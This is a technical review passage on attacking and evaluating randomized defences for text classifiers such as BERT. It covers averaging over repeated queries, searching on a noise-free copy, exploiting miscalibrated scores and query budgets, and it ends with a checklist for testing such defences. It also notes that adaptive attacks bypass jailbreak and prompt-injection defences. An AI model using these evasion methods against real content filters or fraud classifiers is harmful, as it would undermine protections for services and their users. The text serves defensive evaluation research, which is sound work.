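The simplest way to adapt to a randomized defence is to repeat each query and average the answers. Text researchers borrowed this averaging attack from work on images, where it has broken several randomized defences. Wang et al. and Hoang et al. each tried it on their own text defence and found that much of the protection remained, but neither tested the attack under the conditions most favourable to it.

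### Averaging gradients

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine image defences from papers accepted that year at a leading machine-learning conference. All nine were meant to withstand an attacker who had the model's parameters. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, meaning that they left the attacker no usable gradient to follow. Attacks designed to get around this broke six of the seven completely and one partially.

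Some of the seven spoiled the gradient with randomness. One switched off random parts of the network, and another rescaled the image at random. A gradient computed for one random draw shows how to fool the model under that draw, which the next query won't repeat. The attacker therefore aims at the average model. If t is the random transformation and f the classifier,

∇ E[f(t(x))] = E[∇f(t(x))],

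so the gradient of the mean output is the mean of the individual gradients. At each step the attacker draws several transformations, computes a gradient through each, averages them and changes the image accordingly. The attacker needs to know how the defence generates its noise but not the values it will draw. Against both of these defences, the attack cut accuracy to 0%.

The finished image still has to fool a model with new random values. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* therefore describes averaging as a transfer attack, which optimizes an image against the average model and then tries it on one random version. In its experiments, adversarial changes computed under different noise patterns had an average correlation of only 0.08. *Stochastic Security* (2020) argues instead that the average classifier is the right model to test, and that an attacker should take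 enough samples to estimate its output accurately before declaring success.

Attacks in that literature typically use 10 to 30 samples, but the number needed depends on the defence. *Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching* (2019) used ten because more samples brought no significant gain. In tests of *DRIFT* (2025), another image defence, raising the number of samples from 5 to 20 lowered accuracy by about 6 points when the attacker could make only tiny changes, and by about 19 points when it could make larger ones.

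### Attacks that did not need averaging

Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) found in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* that attacks can break many randomized image defences without averaging over random draws. They repeated five published attacks with a single random draw per step. Against random rescaling, the simpler attack succeeded on every image with 200 gradient computations per image, compared with 30,000 in the original attack. Against the defence that switches off parts of the network, it matched the original result with 500 computations instead of 5,000. The other three attacks succeeded 96.1% to 99.0% of the time, with no more computation than before.

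A gradient attack can manage this because it takes hundreds or thousands of small steps, each with new noise, so the errors largely cancel. TextFooler ranks the words once, makes perhaps a dozen replacements and never takes one back, so its errors don't cancel in the same way. Repeated queries should therefore matter more for a greedy word attack than for a gradient attack on images.

Gao and colleagues also argue that a defence loses its benefit as the classifier learns to ignore the noise. They prove this for a simple example in which each input is one number, drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of +1 for one class and −1 for the other. The classifier predicts the class from the sign. The defence adds random noise with a mean of 1, and the attacker can shift the input by a limited amount. For a shift of 0.5 and noise with a standard deviation of 1,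 their formulas give the following results.

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Correct answers that survive the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |
| Noise, classifier unchanged | 71.1% | 60.9% | 85.7% |
| Noise, classifier retrained | 76.0% | 63.8% | 83.9% |
| Noise, retrained, vote over many copies | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |

The last column is the measure that Gao and colleagues use. By that measure the noise helps, and each step that restores clean accuracy removes some of the benefit. But the noise never raises accuracy under attack above that of the undefended classifier. Text defences rely mainly on misleading the attacker's search, and the noise can't do that here because the attacker in this example already knows which way to push.

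Results on text only partly fit the argument. In Wang and colleagues' dynamic tests, training BERT on the noise weakened adverb insertion but slightly strengthened synonym replacement.

### Five copies per step

A word attack has no gradient to average, so it averages scores. It can do this when ranking words, comparing substitutes and checking whether the label has changed. Averaging a score over k repeated queries divides its noise by √k, as the swap formula assumes.

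Wang and colleagues modified TextFooler and BERT-Attack to score each text by submitting five randomized copies of it and averaging the results. The defence replaced words with random synonyms. The table gives accuracy under attack, in per cent.

| Texts | TextFooler, ordinary | TextFooler, averaging | BERT-Attack, ordinary | BERT-Attack, averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | 66.2 | 60.1 | 60.5 | 53.1 |
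| SST-2 | 72.3 | 65.8 | 65.1 | 59.3 |
| Long film reviews | 89.2 | 87.3 | 85.4 | 82.6 |
| Pairs of sentences | 68.1 | 63.4 | 66.5 | 60.2 |

Averaging lowered accuracy by 1.9 to 7.4 points. Undefended BERT scored between 9.5% and 36.2% in the same comparisons, so averaging removed at most 18% of the defence's gain.

Wang and colleagues give three reasons why averaging over random draws helps attackers less with text than with images. An image attack can use a continuous range of changes, whereas a word attack is limited to a finite set of synonyms, and few of the resulting texts may fool the model under most random draws. A word attack also searches through combinations of words instead of following a gradient. Finally, noise weakens an image attack by distorting its gradient, which averaging corrects, but in text, they say, averaging can only filter out adversarial examples that random changes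 would undo.

The shortage of sturdy adversarial texts is plausible, though the experiment doesn't measure it directly. The claim that averaging can only filter is harder to accept, because a word attack uses scores to rank words and compare substitutes, and averaging improves both decisions by making the scores less noisy.

Averaging over repeated queries can also help image attacks that search without gradients. Qin and colleagues tested several of these attacks on CIFAR-10, against a defence that adds Gaussian noise to the image. The attacks could repeat each query ten times, but within the same total of 10,000 queries. Averaging cut the failure rate of the Square attack from 30.1% to 12.1% and that of SignHunter from 36.7% to 19.1%, but raised that of ECO from 72.0% to 79.3%.

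The averaging attack on text was also fairly weak. Averaging over five copies leaves 45% of the original noise in each score. If two words differ in importance by as much as the noise in one score, the attack still ranks them in the wrong order 6% of the time, compared with 24% for single queries. With 50 equally good substitutes, the one with the highest score still looks better than it is by one standard deviation of the original noise.

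The attack may have been weakened further by the way it made its copies. If the attacker replaces 25% of the words at random before submitting a text, and the defence then replaces 25% again, about 44% of the words have changed before the classifier processes it. The mean score would then reflect a noisier model than the one the attacker wants to fool. Submitting the same text five times would avoid this.

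The figures for the ordinary attacks suggest another gap, because they are identical to those for Wang and colleagues' full system, in which a detector decides which texts to randomize. The averaging attack does not try to avoid this detector. It may even make detection more likely, since a copy full of random synonyms probably looks more suspicious than the original. The earlier rough calculation put accuracy on long film reviews at 54% when an attacker used only texts the detector missed, compared with 87.3% here.

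In the test, one averaging attack with five copies did little damage, but this is only weak evidence that averaging in general fails against text.

### AdvFooler with a larger budget

Hoang and colleagues tested averaging with different query budgets against AdvFooler, which adds noise to BERT's hidden vectors. The table gives accuracy under attack, in per cent.

| Texts | Attack | No defence | AdvFooler, ordinary attack | AdvFooler, averaging, same budget | AdvFooler, averaging, ten times the budget |
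|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | TextBugger | 35.2 | 50.1 | 72.2 | 40.5 |
| AG News | TextFooler | 36.8 | 50.1 | 70.2 | 41.0 |
| IMDB | TextBugger | 9.2 | 42.4 | 59.5 | 38.6 |
| IMDB | TextFooler | 11.9 | 49.1 | 59.7 | 41.2 |

With the usual query budget, averaging made the attacks much less successful because they ran out of queries. Hoang and colleagues don't say how many times the attack repeated each query. If it was ten, the limit of about 2,200 queries for an average news item would allow only about 220 different texts, and ranking the words would use about 45 of them. TextFooler needed 317 queries on average even against undefended BERT.

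An attacker who knew that averaging would backfire would use the ordinary attack, which left accuracy at 50.1%. The 72.2% figure therefore overstates the accuracy to expect against an adaptive attacker with that budget.

Averaging with ten times the budget removed about two thirds of the accuracy gain from the AdvFooler defence on AG News. TextBugger reduced accuracy to 40.5%, which is 5.3 points above the undefended model and, with 1,000 texts in each test, a little over two standard errors. More of the gain remained on IMDB, where accuracy under TextBugger was 38.6% with the defence and 9.2% without it.

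The paper gives two different IMDB baselines for AdvFooler under the ordinary TextFooler attack: 49.1% in the main results, which is the figure used above, and 40.7% in the averaging table. The main results list 40.7% for BERT-Attack, so someone may have copied the wrong number. Averaging with the larger budget lowered accuracy by 7.9 points if the baseline is 49.1%, but raised it by 0.5 points if the baseline is 40.7%.

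The paper also contradicts itself about whether it considers this kind of attacker. Its appendix reports the averaging test, but its limitations section says it does not consider an attacker who repeats queries to estimate word importance. The limitations section also predicts that the averaged importance scores would be close to the original model's. If so, enough repeated queries should bring the attack's ranking of words close to what it would have been without the defence.

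On IMDB, the attack may have used too few repeats to average out the noise. Since it could change only 10% of the words, a few bad choices would still have reduced its chance of success. The noise may also make some adversarial texts fail even when the attacker found them using exact scores, and averaging cannot prevent that.

Nguyen and colleagues tested a similar defence on images and found that repeating each query 5 or 10 times weakened it, even when the total number of queries stayed the same, although hidden noise still gave some protection. Averaging can therefore help an attack even under a fixed query budget, depending on how many different inputs the attack needs to try.

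### Searching without the noise

An attacker who has the model's parameters can turn off the noise, search for an adversarial text on the resulting fixed model, and submit that text to the defended model. The search requires no averaging over the noise and no queries to the defended model.

Hoang and colleagues tried this with HotFlip, which uses gradients to choose replacements. They judged each finished text by a majority of five predictions, as in their label-only test.

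| Texts | No defence | AdvFooler, search with noise | AdvFooler, search without noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 37.7% | 60.8% | 48.3% |
| IMDB | 59.3% | 84.4% | 77.3% |

Removing the noise from the search lowered AdvFooler's accuracy by 12.5 points on AG News and 7.1 on IMDB, but the defended model still outperformed undefended BERT by 10.6 and 18.0 points. Because this search ran without noise, the noise must have made some of the finished adversarial examples fail directly. Hoang and colleagues suggest that randomness makes the model behave like a smoothed classifier, which would explain why some adversarial changes stop working. The majority rule may also have helped the defence.

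Shen and colleagues' results allow a similar comparison for TextFooler against dropout and against dynamic attention, which masks heavily attended words. In the table below, the first column of results is the share of initially correct texts that the defended model got wrong both during the attack and on resubmission. The last column multiplies the attack's success rate against the noise-free model by the share of the successful examples that also fooled the defended model on one try. The comparison is approximate because of small differences in clean accuracy.

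| Texts | Defence | Search with noise | Search without noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | Dynamic attention | 13.1% | 15.9% |
| Amazon reviews | Dropout | 11.9% | 22.1% |
| Tweets | Dynamic attention | 27.8% | 26.1% |
| Tweets | Dropout | 24.0% | 29.0% |
| Enron e-mails | Dynamic attention | 3.8% | 16.6% |
| Enron e-mails | Dropout | 3.4% | 17.2% |

Searching on a noise-free copy of the model worked better than querying the defended model in five of the six cases, and more than four times as well on the e-mails. Randomness had made adversarial e-mails much harder to find by querying, but an attacker with a noise-free copy avoided most of that difficulty.

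The method works less well the more the defended model differs from the copy. RanMASK retrains the classifier on masked texts and takes a vote. It kept 85.3% accuracy on AG News against HotFlip examples made without the defence, but TextFooler, which queried RanMASK directly, cut its accuracy to 54.6%. The two attacks differ, but they did about equal damage to undefended BERT on AG News, so most of the gap probably arises because HotFlip searched on a different model from the one it was tested against.

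Shen and colleagues also designed two adaptive attacks against dynamic attention. One required the altered text to draw attention to mostly the same words as the original. The other required it to spread attention evenly, so that the defence would have no obvious words to mask.

On Amazon reviews, the even-attention rule raised each TextFooler example's chance of fooling the defended model from 34% to 55%. But it also reduced the search's success rate on a noise-free model from 47.5% of texts to 6.9%. Overall, the ordinary attack fooled the defended model on about 16% of texts, the same-words attack on 11% and the even-attention attack on 4%. A better attacker would prefer examples that meet the extra rule and use ordinary ones when none exist. Neither adaptive attack repeats queries to average out the noise, so these tests provide little evidence about averaging.

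### Saving queries, and using labels alone

Repeating only the close comparisons saves queries when choosing a substitute, as well as in the ranking. If a word has 50 possible substitutes, scoring each one 21 times takes 1,050 queries. The attacker could instead score all 50 once, score the best 12 four more times, and score the best three of those another 16 times. This takes 146 queries and still gives each of the three finalists 21 scores. One unlucky score can eliminate the best substitute early, but that does little harm if several others would work nearly as well. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Hoang and colleagues tested an attack that allocates its repeats this way, so their results may overstate how many queries averaging requires.

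Attackers can also use averaging when a randomized model hides its scores, by submitting the same text many times and treating the error rate as a score. A fixed model would not reveal this information, because it would return the same label every time.

Getting this information takes many queries. If one text is misclassified 10% of the time and another 20%, the attacker needs about 135 labels for each to tell with 99% reliability which is misclassified more often. If both texts almost always get the correct label, the counts reveal almost nothing. Repeating queries near the boundary would also reduce the random errors that misled the label-only attack on AdvFooler, but Hoang and colleagues' tests don't show how many more queries this would take.

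### The dispute over cost

Proponents of random noise argue that making attacks harder is worthwhile even if a patient attacker can eventually succeed. Qin and colleagues point out that real attackers have limited queries, and that their own defence adds almost no computation because it runs the model only once per query.

In their tests on CIFAR-10, the NES attack failed on 48.4% of images without averaging. With ten repeats and ten times the budget, it still failed on 34.2%, and the average number of queries per success rose from 1,448 to 5,763. Most of the improvement came from the first five repeats, which reduced failures to 36.1%. Hoang and colleagues likewise argue that averaging is impractical against AdvFooler because it needs a tenfold budget.

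The number of times an attacker must repeat a query grows with the square of the noise. Adding noise therefore raises that number quickly, but the defender can add only so much before ordinary users start to get wrong answers.

Critics reply that such estimates depend on the attack. Athalye and colleagues note that one successful method is enough to break a defence, but the defender has to show that no method works. The original attack on random rescaling used 30,000 gradient computations, which would have looked like a substantial obstacle until Gao and colleagues needed only 200. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), which broke a series of published image defences, concludes that randomness rarely helps unless the defence uses it in a principled way. The certificates for voting defences are probably the clearest example of principled use in text, because their proofs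 depend on the random sampling.

Whether a higher price deters an attacker also depends on what success is worth. Suppose each query costs a tenth of a cent. TextFooler's average of 317 queries against undefended BERT on AG News would cost about 32 cents, and its average of 701 against AdvFooler about 70 cents. The whole tenfold budget of 22,000 queries would cost $22, which is too much for one spam message to one person, but trivial for a fraudulent claim worth thousands of dollars or a message that the attacker can send a million times.

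Averaging out the noise takes extra queries, so a query limit can make it hard. With the benchmark's limit of about 2,200 queries per news item, AdvFooler kept 50.1% accuracy under TextBugger, 14.9 points more than undefended BERT. Allowing ten times as many queries reduced the advantage to 5.3 points. The noise is most useful when the limit allows enough queries for an ordinary attack but not enough for averaging.

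To enforce a limit, the service must recognise that many queries belong to the same attack. Shen and colleagues argue that longer attacks should be easier to spot, but Qin and colleagues point out that an attacker can leave long intervals between queries. The service must then store a long history and compare every new input with it.

Storing answers would stop an averaging attack only if it submits exact repeats, which Wang and colleagues' attack did not. Limiting queries does not affect a search on a noise-free copy, because the attacker needs to contact the service only when the text is finished.

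## How to test a randomized text defence

Including an adaptive attack doesn't guarantee a sound test. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* re-examined thirteen defences, most of them for images, from three leading machine-learning conferences. Nearly all the original papers had included an adaptive attack, but new attacks substantially lowered the accuracy of all thirteen defences, most of them to the level of an undefended model. A common fault was to reuse an attack that had broken an earlier defence without adjusting it to the new one. The successful attacks were simpler than the ones they replaced and used only well-known techniques. No single attack strategy would have beaten every defence, so the paper argues that this kind of test can't be automated.

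Language-model security has the same problem. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that stronger adaptive attacks bypass defences against both jailbreaks and prompt injections. Jain, Upman and Gowda (2026), in *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales*, measured the gap for a privacy attack. A tokenizer splits text into pieces (tokens) for a language model. The attacker inspects the tokenizer and tries to work out whether a particular dataset was used to train it. The table gives the attack's AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect attack.

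| Defence | Initial attack | Best adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the most revealing tokens | 0.548 | 0.694 |
| Removing tokens with a training count below 64 | 0.609 | 0.761 |

Jain and colleagues also tested a randomized defence that shuffles the order in which the tokenizer builds its tokens. The adaptive attack scored between 0.710 and 0.712 however strong the shuffling was, because it depends on which rare tokens exist, not their order. A text defence can fail in the same way if it randomizes a word ranking that the attack hardly uses. Another defence limits how much any one website can contribute. Against it, the attack scored 0.523 with a vocabulary of 12,000 tokens, but 0.725 with a realistic 200,000.

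In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) give a checklist based on the mistakes they had seen most often. They warn against following it mechanically, because a useless defence could pass every item and some of the strongest defences fail at least one. Most of the items concern gradient attacks on images, but the reasoning also applies to text.

### Describing the attacker

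A test starts with a written description of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Without one, no experiment could disprove a claim of robustness. Carlini and colleagues assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, but not which random numbers it will draw for the next query. Keeping those numbers secret is an acceptable assumption because the defence draws new ones each time. It would not be acceptable for a fixed random vector added to every output, since an attacker could work out the vector and subtract it.

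Testers should assume that the attacker knows the size and position of the noise, any synonym list, and whether there is a detector. Otherwise, a defence may appear to work only because these details are secret. Testers should also state whether the attacker sees logits, rounded scores, vote shares or only a label.

A test can also overstate a defence's accuracy by giving the defender the attacker's synonym list. TextDefender, the benchmark by Li and colleagues whose limits many later papers adopted, gives the two sides different lists. When SAFER, which votes over random synonyms, used the attacker's list instead, its accuracy under TextFooler on AG News rose from 31.8% to 46.6%. Two other defences that rely on synonyms gained 16 and 11 points. A real defender can't choose the attacker's vocabulary, so the lower figures are the ones to report.

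### Why a fixed query limit favours noise

TextDefender limits the share of words an attack may change, the number of candidate replacements per word and the number of queries, and it sets a minimum similarity to the original text. Li and colleagues chose 50 candidates per word because allowing more hardly lowered accuracy under attack. The query limit follows from that choice, because a greedy attack replaces each word at most once and so needs at most 50 × L queries for replacements in a text of L words. For an average news item of 44 words, that is 2,200 queries.

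That calculation assumes that one query is enough to score a candidate, which is true for a fixed model, so the limit allows almost the whole search. Against a randomized model, an attacker who repeats each query ten times might need 22,000 queries for the same search. The limit would stop the attack after a tenth of those, and the text would count as correctly classified. The same limit therefore restricts attacks on a randomized defence much more than attacks on a fixed one, even if both defences have equally many adversarial texts.

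Li and colleagues also left genetic and swarm searches out of the benchmark because these attacks did poorly under the query limit in preliminary runs. They argue that hardly any model can stay accurate against an attacker with huge numbers of queries, so comparing defences without a limit would be unfair. Carlini and colleagues, by contrast, argue that few realistic attackers could run 100 steps of an attack but not 1,000, assuming an attacker who has a copy of the model and pays only for computing time. A remote service may be able to limit queries, so a paper should report accuracy both under the limit it expects such a service to enforce and without one.

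### Switching the randomness off

Next, the tester removes the randomness and runs the attack on the resulting fixed model. If the attack fails there, the attack itself is faulty, and its failure against the randomized model is only weak evidence that the noise protects the model.

A tester can remove a defence's randomness by setting the noise to zero or by drawing it once and using the same draw for every query. Carlini and colleagues suggest the single draw. AdvFooler adds noise to an ordinary BERT without retraining it, so setting the noise to zero gives back the undefended model. RanMASK trains its classifier on texts with up to 90% of the words hidden, so a fixed mask is a better test than showing the whole text, which would be unlike the inputs the classifier was trained on.

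With the noise off, the tester can also remove the limits on how much the attack may change the text. The attack should then succeed almost every time, because it can replace the text with a real example of the other class. If it doesn't, it probably has a bug or is receiving misleading scores.

### When the scores mislead without any noise

A fixed model can obstruct an attack by being far too confident. For example, a two-class classifier's logit for the correct class might lead by 4 on the intact text, by 2 without the word "tedious" and by 3 without "weak". The confidence scores are 0.982, 0.881 and 0.953, so the importance scores are 0.101 for "tedious" and 0.029 for "weak". If the developer divides the logits by a temperature of 0.1, the leads become 40, 20 and 30. The confidence scores are then all within about two billionths of 1, so ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds them to exactly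 1 and both importance scores become zero.

Raina and colleagues say attacks on such models fail because the scores span a narrow range, which gives the search a poor signal. Rounding is probably an important part of the cause. With two classes, a constant temperature can't change which of two texts scores higher in exact arithmetic, so without rounding, TextFooler's ranking on their film reviews would have stayed the same.

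Extreme underconfidence also obstructs attacks. With a very high temperature, the average confidence on clean reviews was 50.00007%. 32-bit arithmetic can represent only about a dozen values between 50% and that average. Accuracy under the character-level attack DeepWordBug rose from 20.11% to 32.18%, even though the temperature did not change the prediction for any given text.

Such distortion can arise by accident. Raina and colleagues found that the gradient normalization that made the DDi-AT defence overconfident did the same to models trained with other methods. Adding it raised accuracy under TextFooler from 17.82% to 47.22% with ordinary training, and from 19.92% to 58.02% with PGD, a common form of adversarial training. Recalibrating the scores with a new temperature, chosen to fit some labelled reviews, lowered accuracy to 18.79% and 17.73% respectively.

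Recalibrating this way hardly helped the attack on the underconfident model, whose accuracy under DeepWordBug only fell to 31.52%. Raina and colleagues then used a separate set of reviews to search directly for the temperature at which the attack did the most damage, and accuracy fell to 21.98%. The direct search takes longer and sends many similar queries, which a service might notice. Fitting the temperature to labelled reviews needs only ordinary texts, and Raina and colleagues recommend it as the minimum for every evaluation.

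Voting discards information that applying a temperature cannot recover, so Li and colleagues recommend giving the attack the average logits when testing whether a voting defence works.

### What the 2025 benchmark leaves out

Wang and Lin extended TextDefender's comparison to six more datasets, including paraphrase detection and multiple-choice questions that need common sense. They tested four models, seven existing defences and one of their own, and they attacked whole test sets instead of samples. They used two attacks, TextFooler and TextBugger, at the default settings of a software library whose attacks all predate 2021. They left out generative models after two small ones, Llama 3 8B and Phi-3, classified clean texts less accurately than BERT.

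Their comparison includes no randomized defence. They chose methods that need neither a synonym list nor a particular network structure, but the randomized defence RanMASK meets both conditions in Li and colleagues' classification. The comparison's main results also include no adaptive attack and no recalibration.

The missing recalibration may matter a lot, because the two best defences in the benchmark both train the classifier at a high temperature. Raina and colleagues proposed this method, and Wang and Lin added a small adjustment for uncertain texts. Training at a high temperature drives the network's logits further apart. If the finished model then runs at the normal temperature, its scores will be extremely confident, and such scores mislead TextFooler.

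Both groups tested the method on the same collection of short film reviews with a version of DeBERTa. The table gives accuracy under TextFooler.

| Test | Comparison model | High-temperature training |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and Lin, default attack | 9.94% | 47.84% |
| Raina and colleagues, after recalibration | 18.79% | 26.83% |

The gain was 38 points in one test and 8 in the other. The training temperatures differed (10 and 200), and the versions of DeBERTa may have differed too, so recalibration may not explain the whole gap. But a good part of the larger gain could come from distorted scores. Running the benchmark again with recalibrated scores would show how much.

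### Switching the randomness on by degrees

Once the attack works on the fixed model, the tester adds the noise in small steps and records clean accuracy and accuracy under attack at each step. Attack success should fall as the noise grows. If accuracy under attack was already high at zero noise, the training or some other component produced it. If accuracy under attack jumps at the first step, the tester should look for a side effect in the software before crediting the defence.

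Many defences combine noise with other parts, and Carlini and colleagues recommend removing these parts one at a time. They also recommend attacking a version that keeps only the parts not meant to provide security. If that version still looks robust, something incidental is obstructing the attack. Wang and colleagues did not include such a run for their spelling checker in their tests against DeepWordBug.

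### Attacking the whole defended system

The attack should query the whole system as a user would, with the detector, spelling checker, noise and vote all running. Testing the classifier alone can miss an attack that exploits another part of the system. It can also count a text as a successful attack when the detector would have caught it.

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* adds that the attacker's objective must match what counts as success. Suppose a detector sends suspicious texts to a randomizer and lets the rest through unchanged. An attack that only minimizes the classifier's score may settle on a text that scores low but triggers the detector, and the randomizer then repairs it. The attack should instead minimize the chance that the complete system returns the correct label. Wang and colleagues' averaging attack did not do this, because it ignored their detector.

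When a detector can reject texts, a single accuracy figure isn't enough, because a system can resist every attack by rejecting everything. Carlini and colleagues ask for a curve that shows how clean accuracy falls as the detector becomes stricter.

### Averaging, and raising the budget until accuracy levels off

The tester next repeats each query and averages the answers. Carlini and colleagues warn defenders against relying on a large number of possible random draws, because an attack text that works on a moderate number of draws will often work on most of the others.

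Repeating a query on the same candidate leaves fewer queries for new candidates, so the tester should vary the number of repeats and the total query budget separately. The tester can then plot one curve for each number of repeats, showing how accuracy falls as the budget grows. At each budget, the lowest curve is the best estimate of what an informed attacker could achieve. At small budgets, the curve without repeats may well be the lowest, as it was for AdvFooler.

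The search budget is large enough when doubling it no longer helps the attack. Tamber and colleagues show what can happen if a test stops at a smaller budget. They attacked a retriever, a model that finds passages relevant to a search query, by making small edits to irrelevant passages until one ranked first. The smaller search could score up to about 8,200 variants per passage, and the larger one up to about 131,000.

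| Retriever | Success, smaller search | Success, larger search |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 72.2% | 99.7% |
| Trained against such edits | 9.3% | 78.0% |

The special training seemed to reduce attack success by 63 points with the smaller search, but by only 22 with the larger one. There is no evidence that a still larger search would raise attack success against only one of the models. These retrievers involve no randomness, so an attack on a randomized defence could need an even larger search budget before its success rate levels off.

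A random search is a useful check at this stage. If random substitutions fool the model on texts where the ranked attack failed, the ranked attack is missing examples it should have found. In 2019, Carlini and colleagues wrote that randomized models are the most common kind to defeat gradient-free attacks. TextFooler and BERT-Attack don't use gradients, so their failure against a noisy classifier is weak evidence that adversarial texts are scarce.

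### Label-only and transfer attacks

A label-only attack doesn't use the model's scores, so it can expose a defence that only hides or distorts them. It usually needs many more queries than a score-based attack, and against a noisy model it must repeat some queries to tell real label changes from random ones. The tester should therefore give it a separate query budget.

In a transfer attack, the attacker prepares texts on another model and submits only the finished ones to the defended model. Carlini and colleagues recommend making this source model as similar as possible to the defended one and training it on the same data. The same model without the defence is a good start. Carlini and colleagues also prefer examples that the source model gets wrong with high confidence. Most text attacks stop as soon as the label changes, which leaves the text close to the decision boundary, where a little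 noise may restore the correct label. Stored examples from such attacks are therefore likely to understate the danger of transfer.

An attacker who can query the defended model should do at least as well as one who can't. If transferred texts, which are prepared without querying that model, do more damage than a direct attack, the direct attack is failing for a reason that the tester needs to find. In Shen and colleagues' tests on e-mails, texts prepared without the noise were over four times as effective as texts found by querying the noisy model. But a weak transfer attack doesn't show that a defence works. For example, transferred texts did much less damage to the overconfident DDi-AT model than an attack on its recalibrated scores did.

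### Checking the finished texts

The tester then sends each finished text to the defended model again, say 20 times, and counts the errors. These repeated queries separate adversarial texts from texts that the model got wrong by chance. The counts for each text also let the paper report success under several definitions. The tester should send the original texts the same number of times, because the noise alone will cause some errors on those too.

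A text with a 14% chance of an error on each query would still get 20 correct answers in a row about 5% of the time. To rule out an error rate above 1% with 95% confidence, the tester needs about 300 correct answers in a row.

Carlini and colleagues recommend combining attacks text by text, so that a text counts as robust only if it survives all of them. Two attacks that each leave 50% accuracy could together leave anything from 0% to 50%, depending on whether they fool the model on the same texts. With a randomized model, however, this rule also counts accidental errors as successful attacks. If each of ten attacks has a 5% chance of an accidental success on a text, at least one will succeed about 40% of the time. Testers should therefore make the fresh queries before combining the attacks.

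Human readers should also check a sample of the texts that fooled a model, without knowing which model each one fooled. Automatic similarity scores miss some changes of meaning, and noise can make this worse by leading the attack to replace more words than it needs. If readers judge that a review has become positive, a classifier that labels it positive has made no error. If 8 of 100 sampled texts have changed meaning, the 95% confidence interval for the true share is about 4% to 15%.

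Whether a change to the text is valid depends on the task. One of Tamber and colleagues' successful attacks turned half a passage about trees into gibberish, and the retriever ranked it first for a question about caffeine. The passage was still irrelevant to the question, so the ranking was wrong. But a film review damaged that badly might no longer have a correct label.

### How precise the results are

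If a model classifies about half of 1,000 attacked texts correctly, the standard error is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000) ≈ 1.6 percentage points,

and the 95% interval extends about 3 points either way. For the difference between two models tested on separate samples, it extends about 4.4 points. An interval of one point either way would take about 9,600 texts. Using a whole test set helps only if the set is large: Wang and Lin's two collections of film reviews have 1,066 and 1,821 test texts, for margins of about 3.0 and 2.3 points.

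Testing the defended and undefended models on the same texts usually gives a more precise comparison. Suppose that, in an attack on 1,000 texts, the defended model gets 233 right that the undefended model gets wrong, and gets 100 wrong that the undefended model gets right. The defence then improves accuracy by 13.3 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about 3.5 points. Calculating this margin requires keeping both models' results for each text.

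These margins don't cover differences between training runs. After recalibration, accuracy under TextFooler varied by about 4.6 points from run to run for one version of high-temperature training. A defence that involves training therefore needs several training runs with different seeds. Publishing the code and trained models lets others repeat the attack without rebuilding the defence. In their 2018 study of image defences, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner spent five times as long rebuilding the defences as testing them.

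### AdvFooler's tests as a worked audit

Hoang and colleagues' tests of AdvFooler cover most of these steps at least in part.

| Step | What the AdvFooler tests include | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the attacker | Standard attacks and limits; the limitations section excludes repeated queries, which the appendix tests | Partial |
| Switch the noise off | Undefended BERT, which TextFooler cuts from about 94% to 36.8% on AG News | Done |
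| Check the scores | Calibration close to that of undefended BERT | Done |
| Add noise by degrees | Clean accuracy and accuracy under attack at several noise levels | Done |
| Attack the whole system | Attacks query the noisy model, which has no separate detector | Done |
| Average and raise the budget | Two budgets, with no stated number of repeats | Partial |
| Label-only attack | One attack at three noise levels | Done |
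| Transfer attack | HotFlip on a noise-free copy | Partial |
| Recheck finished texts | A majority of five, in the label-only and HotFlip tests only | Partial |
| Check the meaning | The benchmark's automatic limits | Partial |
| Report uncertainty | Single figures from 1,000 texts | Missing |

The most serious gap is in the range of query budgets tested. When TextFooler used averaging and ten times the usual number of queries on AG News, AdvFooler's lead over undefended BERT shrank to 4.2 points, with a margin of error of about 4.3, so the true lead could be zero. Two budgets are too few to show whether accuracy would keep falling with more queries. The attack without averaging was run only with the usual budget, so we also can't tell how much of the drop came from averaging and how much from the extra queries.

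The attack settings also need a fuller description. Undefended BERT's accuracy under TextFooler on AG News was 36.8% in these tests but 10.2% in the DiffuseDef paper, which nominally uses the same limits. The difference of about 27 points is twice AdvFooler's 13.3-point gain in the main test and far too large to be sampling error. AdvFooler's 50.1% can therefore be compared with the other results in the same paper, but not with the 51.5% that Li and colleagues report for FreeLB++, a fixed defence.

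Rechecking the finished texts would be the improvement that needs the fewest extra queries. TextFooler fooled AdvFooler on roughly 440 of the 1,000 news items. Sending each of those texts 20 more times would take about 9,000 queries, little more than 1% of what the attack used. Some of the texts probably fooled the model only by chance, and discounting them would raise AdvFooler's accuracy against an attacker who has one real attempt. Letting the attack make more queries and average the results would lower it. The published accuracy of 50.1% could therefore be too low for a fraudster who can file only one claim and too high for one who can practise on the model without limit.
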